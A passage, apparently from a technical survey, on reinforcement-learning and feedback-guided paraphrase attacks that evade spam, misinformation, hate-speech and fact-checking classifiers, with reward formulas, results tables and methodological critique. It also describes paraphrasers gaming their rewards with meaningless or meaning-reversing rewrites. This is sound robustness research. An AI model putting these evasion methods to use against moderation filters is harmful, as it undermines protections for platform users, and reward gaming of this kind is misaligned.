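The baseline is 0.20, and the paraphraser samples the "livelier" rewrite, so r − b is 0.40. Suppose the model stores one number for each rewrite and converts these numbers to probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their sum. With a step size of 1, the update adds 0.40 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.32 to the number for "livelier". It subtracts 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 from the number for "boring" and 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 from the number for "sharp". The new probabilities are 0.59 for "boring", 0.31 for "livelier" and 0.11 for "sharp".

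The "sharp" rewrite, which reverses the meaning, has gained a little probability because "boring" lost so much. Its probability will fall when the paraphraser samples it, since its reward of zero is below the baseline.

The drift penalty was zero in this update because the model hadn't changed yet. The next time it samples "livelier", with β = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × log(0.306 / 0.200) = 0.17, so the push towards that rewrite falls from 0.40 to 0.23. If training continues long enough, the probability of each rewrite becomes proportional to ρ(x′ | x) · exp(r / β). With β = 0.4, "boring" and "livelier" get 47 percent each and "sharp" gets 5 percent. With the weaker penalty of β = 0.1, "livelier" gets 98 percent, so the reward is higher but there is almost no variety.

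A real paraphraser can produce a vast number of sentences. It uses the same weights for every text, so what it learns from one changes how it rewrites others, and both useful and bad tricks spread.

### Two early systems

Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, trained a rewriting model against a naive Bayes spam filter, using emails from the energy company Enron. The reward was

r = λ · P(legitimate) + (1 − λ) · similarity

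where P(legitimate) is the filter's probability that the rewritten email isn't spam, and a separate model measures the similarity. Wong tried values of λ from 0.5 to 0.95.

The model learned to replace words such as "medication" and "software" with less suspicious ones, but most of the printed rewrites were still far from passing the classifier. One raised an email's probability of being legitimate thirteenfold, from about 4 to 50 in 100 quadrillion. Every training run broke down within one to four epochs (passes through the training texts), so Wong could not measure a success rate.

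One likely problem is that Wong's model could at first only reproduce emails. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, first trained theirs on 5 million pairs of paraphrases, with some misspellings mixed in. Their reward was 1 minus the classifier's probability for the true label, plus half the rewrite's similarity to the original in meaning, plus a quarter of its similarity in spelling. The baseline was the reward for the rewrite the model would produce by always choosing the most probable next word. Training therefore made a sampled rewrite more probable only if its reward was higher than the baseline.

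The target for film reviews was a small neural network with 90.0 percent accuracy. Rewrites from the pretrained model reduced its accuracy to about 56 percent, and rewrites from the model after reinforcement learning reduced it to 18.5 percent. On news topics, accuracy fell from 89.1 percent to about 59 percent with the pretrained model and about 25 percent after reinforcement learning. These drops are fairly direct evidence that training on the classifier's responses helps, since the two versions of the attacker otherwise had the same design and pretraining.

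People labelled 100 of the successful film-review rewrites, and 94.6 percent of their labels matched the original ones. But they rated the rewrites' similarity to the original reviews at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, and some rewrites relied on misspellings rather than paraphrase.

### Constraints as conditions

In both of these rewards, fooling the classifier can make up for losing the meaning. If λ is 0.5 in Wong's formula, a nonsense email with a 0.99 probability of being legitimate and a similarity of 0.20 earns 0.60. A faithful rewrite that hardly changes the filter's output, with a probability of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.95, earns 0.48.

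Roth and colleagues instead give no reward at all to a rewrite that breaks a constraint. Their formula is

r = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · V))

where V is the fall in the classifier's probability for the correct label, and δ is 1 if the rewrite meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. There are five constraints:

- an entailment model puts the probability that the rewrite contradicts the original below 0.2;
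- the two texts have an embedding similarity of at least 0.8;
- a grammar model gives the rewrite at least a 0.5 probability of being acceptable English;
- the lengths differ by no more than 30 characters;
- the rewrite doesn't start or end with a phrase such as "however", unless the original did.

The reward reaches its maximum of 10 once the probability has fallen by 0.29, so a rewrite that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.70 earns as much as one that changes the verdict. This makes learning easier, because the model can earn rewards before it has fooled the classifier, but it also means that the average reward can be high even when the success rate is low.

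Roth and colleagues trained a paraphraser, based on the language model T5, on two small datasets, one of 2,972 film-review sentences and one of 1,370 snippets of financial news. In the tests, it wrote 48 rewrites of each text, and the attack succeeded if at least one rewrite met the constraints and changed the classifier's verdict. They compared it with the untrained paraphraser and with nine word-substitution attacks under the same constraints. The table gives success rates and average queries per text for some of these.

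| Attack | Film reviews | Financial news |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained paraphraser | 14.5%; 48 | 11.3%; 48 |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5%; 48 | 88.1%; 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7%; 52 | 50.9%; 72 |
| Most successful word attack | 93.9%; 976 | 91.2%; 1,331 |

Both paraphrasers used beam search here to look for the 48 most probable rewrites. The untrained model did better with other ways of choosing rewrites, reaching 30.6 and 21.4 percent, so the table somewhat overstates the gain from training. The trained model's figures also come from the best of three runs, which varied a lot. The paper's text gives lower beam-search success rates for the trained model than the table does, 61.9 and 82.0 percent, and doesn't explain the difference.

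Three of the paper's co-authors judged whether rewrites of 41 financial texts kept the original sentiment, without knowing which attack had produced each rewrite. Every rewrite from the untrained paraphraser kept it, compared with 59 percent from the trained one and 50 percent from the most successful word attack. Training had evidently made the paraphraser worse at preserving sentiment. The trained paraphraser still did better overall, because the version they judged had succeeded on about 80 percent of the texts, and the untrained one on 13 percent.

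The method also worked on questions sorted by the type of answer they need, where training raised the success rate against BERT from 42.2 to 95.8 percent. One of the printed successes changes "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" The original asks for a place, while the rewrite probably asks for directions. The classifier labeled the rewrite "abbreviation", which is wrong for either question, but the rewrite isn't a good paraphrase.

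### TPRL and the retrained classifier

Kassem and Saad returned to a weighted sum for TPRL, but used mutual implication to measure the meaning:

r = 0.5 · [1 − P(true label)] + 0.5 · MI(x, x′)

A copy of the original scores about 0.5 if the classifier is confident, because it keeps all the meaning but doesn't fool the classifier. A rewrite that says the opposite and reverses the classifier's verdict also scores about 0.5. Only a rewrite that keeps the meaning and reverses the verdict scores close to 1.

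TPRL first trains the language model FLAN-T5 on 76,857 pairs of paraphrases, excluding pairs that share too many words or keep them in a similar order, so that the model learns to make larger changes. The reinforcement learning then uses a drift penalty with β = 0.2 and a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the model. PPO compares the new probability of each choice with its probability before the update, and stops rewarding increases beyond a set ratio. With a limit of 20 percent, PPO would have stopped rewarding increases in the probability of the "livelier" rewrite in the earlier example at 0.24, whereas the plain update raised it to 0.31.

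The experiments covered five datasets: two of film reviews and one each of news topics, offensive tweets and hate speech. There were five target classifiers, all based on BERT or its successors. Kassem and Saad don't give ordinary success rates. They report each classifier's accuracy on the rewrites produced by each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. These are the results for three of the five:

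| Target | SCPN | StyleAdv | Untrained paraphraser | TPRL | TPRL after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 69.4% | 30.6% | 64.4% | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 82.5% | 28.0% | 89.8% | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| DeBERTa (large) | 74.8% | 36.8% | 63.4% | 34.7% | 47.8% |

TPRL fooled the classifiers far more often than the same paraphraser without reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough, though, because the version without reinforcement learning produced too few acceptable rewrites on three of the datasets. StyleAdv looks about as strong as TPRL, but in the human check described earlier, most of StyleAdv's rewrites lost the original sentiment, while most of TPRL's kept it.

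For the last column, Kassem and Saad added TPRL's rewrites of the training texts to the training data and retrained each classifier from scratch. Accuracy on TPRL's test rewrites rose by about 8 points on average over the five classifiers, but each classifier still got more than half of the rewrites wrong. Their accuracy on ordinary film reviews changed by between −0.3 and +1.2 points. Retraining BERT on StyleAdv's rewrites raised its accuracy against StyleAdv by more, from 30.6 to 54.3 percent, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 90.9 to 87.9 percent. This may be because most of those rewrites no longer matched their labels.

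The retrained classifiers faced the same attack as before. An attacker who trained a new paraphraser against the retrained classifier might do better.

### Learning one classifier's weaknesses

In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) consider attackers who work against the same platform for a long time, such as organised spreaders of misinformation. Their system, XARELLO, first trains against one classifier and then attacks new texts with its weights frozen. Each action replaces one word, or part of a word, with one of 20 candidates that BERT suggests, so XARELLO edits the existing text rather than writing new sentences.

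XARELLO uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action instead of adjusting the probability of a whole rewrite. The reward is 1 if a replacement changes the verdict, and otherwise the change in the classifier's score in the right direction. The target for the estimate is

Q(text, replacement) = reward + 0.5 · (highest Q available afterwards)

If a replacement moves the score by only 0.10 but makes possible another one worth 0.60, its target value is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40. XARELLO can therefore learn to make a change that achieves little on its own. It chooses replacements at random at first, but only 10 percent of the time by the later stages of practice.

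The table gives the share of verdicts changed and the average number of queries per text, with BERT as the target.

| Task | BERT-Attack | XARELLO without practice | XARELLO after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 77.0%; 147 | 86.2%; 74 | 99.5%; 7 |
| Propaganda | 69.7%; 80 | 76.9%; 90 | 96.2%; 30 |
| Rumours | 43.9%; 774 | 33.3%; 764 | 43.6%; 632 |
| News bias | 96.5%; 648 | 56.0%; 600 | 58.3%; 564 |

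Training XARELLO helped a lot in fact-checking and propaganda detection, where the texts are short, but little with the long news articles, which can offer more than 10,000 possible replacements. During training, XARELLO could make at most five changes per attempt, which rarely altered an article's classification. Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters, resisted the attacks no better than BERT when used as a fact-checker. XARELLO fooled it on 99.5 percent of the texts, also with about seven queries each.

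These percentages don't measure how many rewrites were valid. Przybyła and colleagues read 67 successful rewrites of propaganda and found that XARELLO relied heavily on replacing parts of words, often producing non-words such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". It also replaced strong words with bland ones, turning "that type of injustice" into "that type of work", and a detector may well be right not to classify the second phrase as propaganda.

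### The cost of training

XARELLO uses seven queries per text after training, but training itself takes far more. For fact-checking, it goes through 3,200 training texts 20 times, with five attempts at each text and up to five changes per attempt. Each round is followed by a test on another 400 texts. The total is between 360,000 and 1.8 million queries, depending on how quickly the attempts succeed. After training, XARELLO uses about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-Attack, so it would need to attack between 2,600 and 13,000 texts to make up for the training queries, while the test set contained only 405.

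The method of Roth and colleagues can require even more queries. In each epoch, the paraphraser writes one rewrite of each training text for the update, then 48 more of each training and validation text to update the baselines and check progress. For the film reviews, this comes to about 163,000 rewrites per epoch, or 16 million over the maximum of 100 epochs. The real number of queries is lower, because training may stop early and rewrites that break a constraint don't need to go to the classifier. But at 16 million queries, the attack would have to process about 17,600 texts before it used fewer queries in total than the most successful word attack.

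The queries needed for training may not be a problem for a filter's own operator, since they use only computing time. An outsider would have to pay for them and avoid being blocked. Przybyła and colleagues note that what an attacker can learn in practice also depends on how often the platform updates its model, because an update may make some of the earlier training useless.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

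A paraphraser will learn to exploit any weakness in the reward, even if its output is no longer a paraphrase. In Wong's experiments, the model learned to output a string of words common in Enron's business emails, because the filter's high score for them outweighed the loss of similarity. Spammers have long added innocent words to their adverts, but here the words replaced the advert.

Roth and colleagues had to change their reward repeatedly as new tricks appeared. They list the tricks as variations on the review "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye":

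- cutting the text down to "safe conduct.";
- filling the available length with "and and and";
- adding a phone number;
- writing "fails to fail to hit", which turns the criticism into praise.

They added the length limit to stop very short rewrites, and the rule on "however" because the model was softening reviews with such phrases. No rule specifically targeted the other tricks, although some broke the existing constraints.

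When a paraphrasing model learns to raise its reward without preserving the meaning of the original text, the reward usually keeps rising while human ratings of meaning preservation fall. An automatic measure that is part of the reward won't reveal this, because the model has been trained to score well on it. Testers need to check a sample of the rewrites at intervals during training, using either human raters or a measure that isn't part of the reward.

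### Collapse onto one trick

A paraphraser can also get a high reward by repeating whatever worked first. Wong's runs all ended in mode collapse, where the model kept writing the same few meaningless words.

Milder forms are harder to notice because each rewrite looks reasonable on its own. Roth and colleagues show six successful rewrites of a sentence about net sales falling from EUR 59.9 million to EUR 49.8 million. All six say that sales "were limited to" the lower figure, and three cut the higher figure off at "59". The researchers found that their model learned which phrases affected the sentiment of many texts and inserted them repeatedly. With random sampling, the number of different word pairs in its rewrites also fell noticeably during training.

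Counting distinct phrases in the successful rewrites is a simple way to detect whether the model is repeating itself. A high success rate may come from a single fault in the classifier, which is useful to know about but provides little information about faults that the rewrites no longer test. A stronger drift penalty preserves more variety, as in the worked example, but fewer rewrites succeed.

### Overfitting to one classifier

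The reward comes from one classifier, so a paraphraser may learn to exploit weaknesses that other classifiers don't share. A tester can check for this by submitting the paraphraser's rewrites to a second classifier trained for the same task. If the rewrites fool only the first classifier, the paraphraser has overfitted to it.

Kassem and Saad's evidence for calling TPRL's policy "universal" comes from retraining. BERT-large improved from 91.4 to 93.2 percent on ordinary film reviews when they retrained it on rewrites aimed at RoBERTa-base, and to 92.6 percent when they used rewrites aimed at BERT-large itself. This shows that the rewrites were useful training data for another model, but not that they would have fooled it. Przybyła and colleagues claim instead that such examples work only on the classifier they were made for, but their experiments don't test this either.

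A model can also overfit to its training texts. XARELLO's results on unseen texts were levelling off after 20 rounds, and a preliminary trial with 50 rounds suggested that more training would make it overfit.

### Sparse rewards

All five systems used score feedback, which gives the paraphraser some credit for a rewrite that moves the score in the right direction. With label-only feedback, the natural reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If every rewrite in a batch fails and the baseline is also 0, then r − b is 0 for all of them and the model learns nothing about how to fool the classifier.

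Batches with no successful rewrite would be common at the start of training. On the question dataset, about 4 percent of the untrained paraphraser's rewrites fooled BERT. At that rate, about 27 percent of 32-rewrite batches would contain no successes. Against a classifier fooled a tenth as often, 88 percent of batches would contain none.

Long texts can cause the same problem even when scores are available, as XARELLO's results on news articles suggest. In one case, against BERT-base on hate speech, TPRL's rewrites earned such low rewards that it never found an effective policy. The sign of this failure is a reward that stays flat and low from the start, and testers can't infer from it whether the classifier is robust.

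Wong tried to get around the problem by training only on the 171 spam messages the filter classified with the least confidence, where a small change was more likely to matter. The rewrites became more meaningful, and one of them raised the filter's estimated probability that the email was legitimate from 0.008 to 0.984, though the rewritten email was barely coherent. The training still collapsed after several epochs.

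## What does feedback over several rounds add to a single attempt?

The attackers in the last section used feedback to change a model's weights. An attacker can also keep the weights fixed and use the classifier's response to one rewrite to decide what to try next. The success rate of such an attack rises with every round, but it would also rise if the attacker ignored every response, because each round is another chance to succeed. To measure what feedback adds, a tester has to compare the attack with the same number of independent attempts on the same texts.

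### More tries without learning

In the earlier example, ten independent attempts with a 5 percent chance each had about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. That figure assumes that all texts are equally difficult. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 41 percent chance on a tenth of the texts and a 1 percent chance on the rest. The average is still 5 percent, but the success rate grows much more slowly:

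| Independent attempts | All texts at 5% | Mixed texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 50 | 92% | 46% |
| 100 | 99% | 67% |

Attempts succeed on the easy texts early, so later attempts go to the hard ones. In the mixed group, the chance of success on a remaining text is 5 percent in the first round but only about 1 percent in the tenth. An attack with feedback would therefore have to exceed 19 percent to show that feedback helped, not the 40 percent calculated from the average. A tester who used the 40 percent benchmark might see an attack reach 30 percent and conclude that feedback had done harm, when it had added 11 percentage points.

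*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in data on language models that made many attempts at the same tasks, including 128 maths problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average over all problems improved much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law appears when enough problems have a success probability close to zero.

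If each attempt on a text has a 0.5 probability of success, every further attempt halves the chance that all of them fail. But if success probabilities vary across many texts and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many attempts.

A small test can also miss weaknesses that more attempts would expose. If each attempt on a text has a 1 percent chance of success, all ten attempts will fail about 90 percent of the time, so ten attempts can't reliably distinguish that text from one on which every attempt would fail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to the spread of single-attempt success rates and using it to predict the results of many more attempts. On artificial data, this method's estimates of how fast the average success rate would rise had about a tenth of the relative error of the usual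 method's estimates.

Early research on word substitution rarely compared search methods on equal terms. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) criticised earlier attacks for ignoring the number of queries and for comparing search methods that had different sets of words to choose from. Their attack needed 75 percent fewer queries on average.

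Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, tried simple rules that picked near neighbours of words without consulting the classifier. These rules had substantial success under strict constraints and succeeded almost always under loose ones, with about a tenth of the queries. Search methods that estimated gradients from the classifier's responses brought no improvement under the strict constraints. An attack that uses feedback can evidently succeed for other reasons. Berger and colleagues attribute these results to the benchmarks, whose tasks they think were too easy and whose constraints too strict to separate good search methods from bad ones.

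### How much one verdict can tell

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. It carries less if the attacker could have guessed the answer. When an attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the average information in the verdict is

H = −0.05 · log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 · log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

Most of the verdicts are failures, and each failure carries only 0.07 bits, because the attacker expected it.

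An attack that stops at its first success and receives only verdicts can learn even less from feedback, because every verdict before the last is "blocked". The attacker could have written all ten rewrites in advance, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed, and submitted them in order. The verdicts affect only when the attack stops, not which rewrite it tries next. Such an attack can still beat independent attempts, because a rewrite that differs from nine failed ones may have a better chance than a tenth of the same kind. This advantage comes from variety rather than from learning about the classifier.

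Label-only attacks that start from a text with the new verdict and work back toward the original get more information from each query. Near the classifier's decision boundary, either verdict is plausible, so each query yields closer to a full bit.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind that learns within a single text. Like earlier label-only attacks, it starts from random synonym swaps. It then repeatedly proposes a new synonym for one of the changed words. Before using a query, it estimates whether the proposal is promising from its similarity to the original, its fluency, and how often changes to that word have gone with a changed verdict so far. In a film review, for example, if changes to "drags" had often kept the new verdict while changes to "plot" rarely had, LBA would favour further changes to "drags". It can also return to a word it has already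 replaced, unlike attacks that settle on a replacement for one word before moving to the next.

Learning from a classifier's verdicts takes many queries. *PivotAttack* (2026) tested word-substitution attacks that see only the classifier's label, with budgets of 50 to 500 queries, and its method's lead over the others grew with the budget. With 100 queries against one of the target models, the method changed the verdict on 50.6 percent of film-review sentences but only 16.8 percent of Yelp reviews, which are usually longer.

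Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for the number of queries an attacker needs:

N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I

where ε is the chance of failure that the attacker accepts and I is the number of bits each response reveals about whether the attack will work. For a 1 percent chance of failure, this gives about 7 queries at one bit per response, 23 at 0.29 bits and more than 660 at 0.01 bits. They present the formula as a strict minimum, but it can't be one in every case. A single error-free answer settles a yes-or-no question, while the formula asks for seven. It is more useful as a rule for how the cost changes with the amount of feedback.

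Their experiments support that rule. They attacked seven language models while varying how much of each model's output the attacker could see. When the attacker used the responses to revise its queries, the number of queries it needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the information in each response, so doubling the information roughly halved the queries. This relationship did not hold for attackers that only paraphrased a starting text until something worked, because they didn't use the extra information. A successful attack took about a thousand queries if the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred if it also saw the model's probabilities, and a few dozen if it saw the model's written reasoning. The targets were chat models, but the same relationship explains why an attack on a classifier takes more queries when its score is hidden.

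The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the classifier. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of a scale, since an attacker with unlimited queries eventually knows exactly what the classifier does. It derives a minimum number of queries from the entropy of the classifier's decision boundary, which measures how unpredictable the boundary is. On this account, some ways of training a classifier make it inherently harder to attack with few queries.

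### Small changes guided by a score

TREPAT is the system behind the 2025 study of misinformation detectors by Przybyła and colleagues. It combines a language model's rewrites with score feedback, in five steps:

1. Split the text into sentences, and long sentences into phrases, because small language models often leave things out when they rewrite long passages.
2. Have a language model write several versions of each fragment.
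3. Compare each version with the original fragment and list the separate changes. Discard any that only add or delete words, or that affect more than two thirds of the fragment or a third of the text.
4. Submit versions of the text with one change each. Keep the five that lower the score of the original label most, add another change to each, and continue until the verdict changes.
5. If the changes run out, generate new ones from the best version so far.

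A language model might rewrite the earlier film review, "The plot drags, the jokes fall flat, and I left before the end," as "The story drags, the jokes don't land, and I walked out before the end." TREPAT can test these three changes one at a time, then in pairs, then all together, which takes seven queries. If "don't land" alone changes the verdict, the other two changes aren't needed, and the result stays closer to the original.

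Przybyła and colleagues mostly allowed 50 queries per text, because estimates of social media posting limits range from 10 to 100 posts a day. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed when BERT was the target.

| Texts (average words) | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, random word order | TREPAT, whole rewrites | TREPAT, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24) | 34.6% | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
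| Fact-checking (41) | 30.9% | 16.8% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumours (320) | 5.3% | 6.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| News articles (709) | 0% | 11.0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article, against BERT and the three other target models. It had done far better on such articles in the XARELLO experiments, but with hundreds of queries for each. Here it used all 50 queries to rank the words of a typical article, so it replaced none of them.

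Przybyła and colleagues therefore also tested a version that skips this step and takes the words in random order. It succeeded on 11 to 28 percent of the news articles, depending on the target. Collecting feedback had lowered the success rate on these texts because the attacker ran out of queries before it could use any of it. On the short propaganda texts, the ranking made no difference against BERT, while on the fact-checking texts it nearly doubled the success rate.

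The last two columns of the table give a rough test of what the search on scores adds within TREPAT. The version with whole rewrites, which leaves out that search, changed more verdicts than the full version in all 16 combinations of task and target, and used fewer queries. But the search kept the texts closer to the originals. On propaganda, with the larger of two Gemma models as the target, the average semantic similarity was 0.72 for the full version, which makes small changes, and 0.41 for whole rewrites. Many of the extra successes from whole rewrites may therefore be texts whose meaning changed.

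The best attack also depends on the number of queries allowed. Przybyła and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10, 50, 100 and 250 queries, using the BODEGA score, which combines attack success with similarity to the original text. Both versions of TREPAT were clearly ahead with 10 to 100 queries. BeamAttack, a word-substitution method designed for unlimited queries, performed strongly only at 250.

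Testing with a small attack budget can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested adversarial training on a model that scores how well texts match a search query. The training seemed to help much more against a search limited to about 8,000 versions of a text than against one that could try about 131,000.

Two linguists compared TREPAT's successful rewrites with those of the best word-substitution attack for each task and target. They saw 350 pairs without knowing which attack had produced which text. These are the shares of clear choices that went to TREPAT:

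| Texts | Better at keeping the meaning | More natural |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Fact-checking | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| Rumours | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| News articles | 75.0% | 59.4% |

The printed examples show why TREPAT did better on meaning. Given the statement that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986, BERT-Attack changed the year to 1987. TREPAT kept the year but produced the clumsy phrase "american 1986 american movie". In another example, BERT-Attack gave Sleipnir, the eight-legged horse of Norse myth, six legs, while TREPAT kept the number but wrote "eight hooves!"

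However, a preference for one rewrite over another doesn't show that either is valid. Most of the word-substitution rewrites that people checked in the InCrediblAE competition had lost the original meaning, so being preferred to such rewrites is weak evidence of validity. The two linguists also agreed about naturalness in only 63 percent of their choices, which makes the small differences in that column hard to interpret.

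TREPAT needs the classifier's score, not just its decision. Przybyła and colleagues chose this so that companies could use the method to test their own filters but outsiders couldn't easily use it against them. Its results at 50 queries are therefore not a good guide to what an ordinary user could do with 50 posts. They also found that language models often replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that stray too far from the original. This would probably be a bigger problem in tests of abuse filters, which may be meant to catch that crude wording.

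### Ten tries with only a verdict

Bethany and colleagues put the attacker closer to an ordinary user's position, with ten queries per claim and true-or-false verdicts. They attacked four automated fact-checkers, which look for evidence about a claim and then compare the claim with it. The claims were 500 political statements that the website PolitiFact had rated.

As before, one language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first model's instructions after a failed attempt. In the "full history" variant, the second model receives all earlier attempts on that claim and their results, while in the "previous step" variant it receives only the latest attempt and its result. In the "attacker only" variant, the instructions stay the same.

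The "attacker only" variant also had ten tries per claim, although Bethany and colleagues sometimes describe it as non-iterative. This makes it close to repeated sampling, so comparing it with "full history" distinguishes the gain due to feedback from the gain due to more tries. The last column below estimates how many unrevised tries would match ten tries with full history, assuming all claims are equally difficult.

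| Fact-checker | Attacker only | Previous step | Full history | Unrevised tries needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 20.11% | 25.00% | 30.35% | 16 |
| Verifact | 35.92% | 39.56% | 40.34% | 12 |
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 18.14% | 19.95% | 14 |
| ClaimBuster | 95.02% | 93.05% | 97.02% | 12 |

By this estimate, feedback had the same effect as two to six additional tries. The true number is probably higher, because some claims are much harder than others, so extra unrevised tries would help less than the formula implies. Most of the success still came from rewriting the claim ten times.

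Bethany and colleagues say that feedback adds most against the most robust targets. This fits the small gain against ClaimBuster, where almost any rewrite worked. But the gain against Perplexity, the most robust system, was 5.4 percentage points, about half the 10.2-point gain against ICL.

The smaller gains are also uncertain. For the three modern systems, Bethany and colleagues give margins of error of 3.5 to 4.3 points on the full-history rates, calculated for 500 claims. But Perplexity's rate of 19.95 percent is impossible with 500 claims, because each success would add 0.2 points. The rates seem to be based only on the claims that each system classified correctly before the attack. Perplexity had 431 of these, and 86 successes would give 19.95 percent. With these smaller samples, the margins grow to about 4.8 points for ICL, 4.7 for Verifact and 3.8 for Perplexity.

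The difference between the two variants is less certain than either variant's rate. If we treat the runs as independent samples, feedback adds 10.2 ± 6 points against ICL, 5.4 ± 5 against Perplexity, and 4.4 ± 7 against Verifact. Only the gain against ICL is clearly more than chance. Both variants attacked the same claims, so comparing them claim by claim might give a more precise answer.

It is also unclear what the second model learned. Besides the fact-checker's verdicts, it received the similarity scores and the results of the automatic checks on meaning and readability. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to pass the checks, which would waste fewer tries even if the model learned nothing about the fact-checker. An experiment that gave the model the check results but not the verdicts could separate the effect of learning to pass the checks from that of learning to fool the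 fact-checker. The verdicts may have had some influence, because when a rewrite fools the fact-checker but fails a check, the verdict still shows the model that the rewrite partly succeeded.

Bethany and colleagues compared their attack with four established attacks that change words or characters. The best of the four succeeded on only 3.90 percent of claims against the modern systems. But these attacks need scores, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so the researchers ran them on a substitute model, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar statements. They also allowed only ten queries to the substitute, far fewer than such attacks normally use.

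Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is uneven, but argue that the "attacker only" results show that most of the advantage comes from rewriting whole sentences. Those results do rule out the revised instructions as the main cause. However, they can't rule out direct access to the target, because the "attacker only" variant had it too.

The figures for ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords, need separate caution because Bethany and colleagues counted it as an error when the system reported that it didn't have enough information. A reworded claim could therefore count as a successful evasion when ClaimBuster had only failed to find a match.

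The successful rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals. On the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher numbers mean easier text, the originals averaged 64 and the rewrites 40 to 43. Bethany and colleagues therefore tried a defence in which GPT-4o simplifies each claim before the fact-checker sees it:

| Fact-checker | Success rate without simplification | With simplification |
|---|---|---|
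| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% |

These are large reductions for a simple measure, but the defence seems to have been tested only on rewrites that the attacker optimised without the defence in place. An attacker that received verdicts on the simplified text might find rewrites that still evade the classifier after simplification. GPT-4o also had instructions to remove ambiguous qualifiers, and removing "reportedly" from an honest claim changes its meaning.

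### Fixed or tailored instructions

If the way an attacker uses feedback matters, analyzing each failure more carefully should help. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Insight to Exploit* with two attackers that both had up to eight rounds of feedback and saw only the target's verdict. The static attacker is a language model with fixed instructions that is told after each round whether its rewrite fooled the target and was similar enough to the original. In the dynamic attacker, a language model also suggests why the target gave its verdict, and another turns this explanation into new instructions for the rewriter.

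The target classifiers were Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. In each test, the target model also filled every role in the attack. Each dataset had 100 texts, except the second spam collection, which had 300. The attacks covered only texts that the target had initially classified correctly.

| Texts | Llama-3-70B: static | Llama-3-70B: dynamic | GPT-4o: static | GPT-4o: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 74.0% | 63.5% | 25.3% | 51.5% |
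| Other spam | 75.4% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| Hate speech | 89.7% | 98.9% | 92.0% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 60.0% | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| False political claims | 100% | 100% | 63.1% | 65.5% |

The dynamic attacker did better in six of the ten comparisons, the static one in two, and they tied in two. Both of the static attacker's wins were on spam with Llama-3-70B. Sultana and colleagues read those rewrites and found that many contained only fragments of the original message, although Llama had rated them as similar to it. The dynamic attacker's rewrites kept more of the content.

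With GPT-4o, the dynamic attacker cost 7 cents per text and the static one 1.5 cents, so the static attacker could have made more than four separate runs on each text for the same money. For anyone whose budget is in dollars, its success rate over four runs would be a fairer comparison, although those runs would use more queries to the target.

The dynamic attacker succeeded on many texts in its first rounds, and on some before it received any feedback. Different attacks also tended to succeed on the same texts. Both findings suggest that some texts were much easier to attack than others, as in the mixed group above. The eight-round success rates alone therefore can't show how much the feedback helped. Sultana and colleagues compared two ways of using feedback, but they didn't test a version that made eight independent attempts.

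A more serious problem is that the rewrites may not have been valid. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites of hate speech and toxic comments were often less aggressive than the originals. In one printed example, the tailored instructions call for a respectful version of an offensive tweet, and the rewrite replaces the insult with "this person", so a classifier would be right to accept it. Another rewrite changes the meaning of a false claim, from a congressman being responsible for a federal loan guarantee to his having supported it.

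This also affects their evidence on transfer. The dynamic attacker's successful rewrites fooled other classifiers 68 to 100 percent of the time, and 100 percent of the time for hate speech. We would expect that result if the rewrites had removed the insults, so it is remarkable only if the texts were still hateful. More rounds also give an attacker more chances to find a rewrite that passes a lenient similarity check without keeping the meaning, so a rising success rate may partly reflect the checker's mistakes.

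### Feedback from other texts

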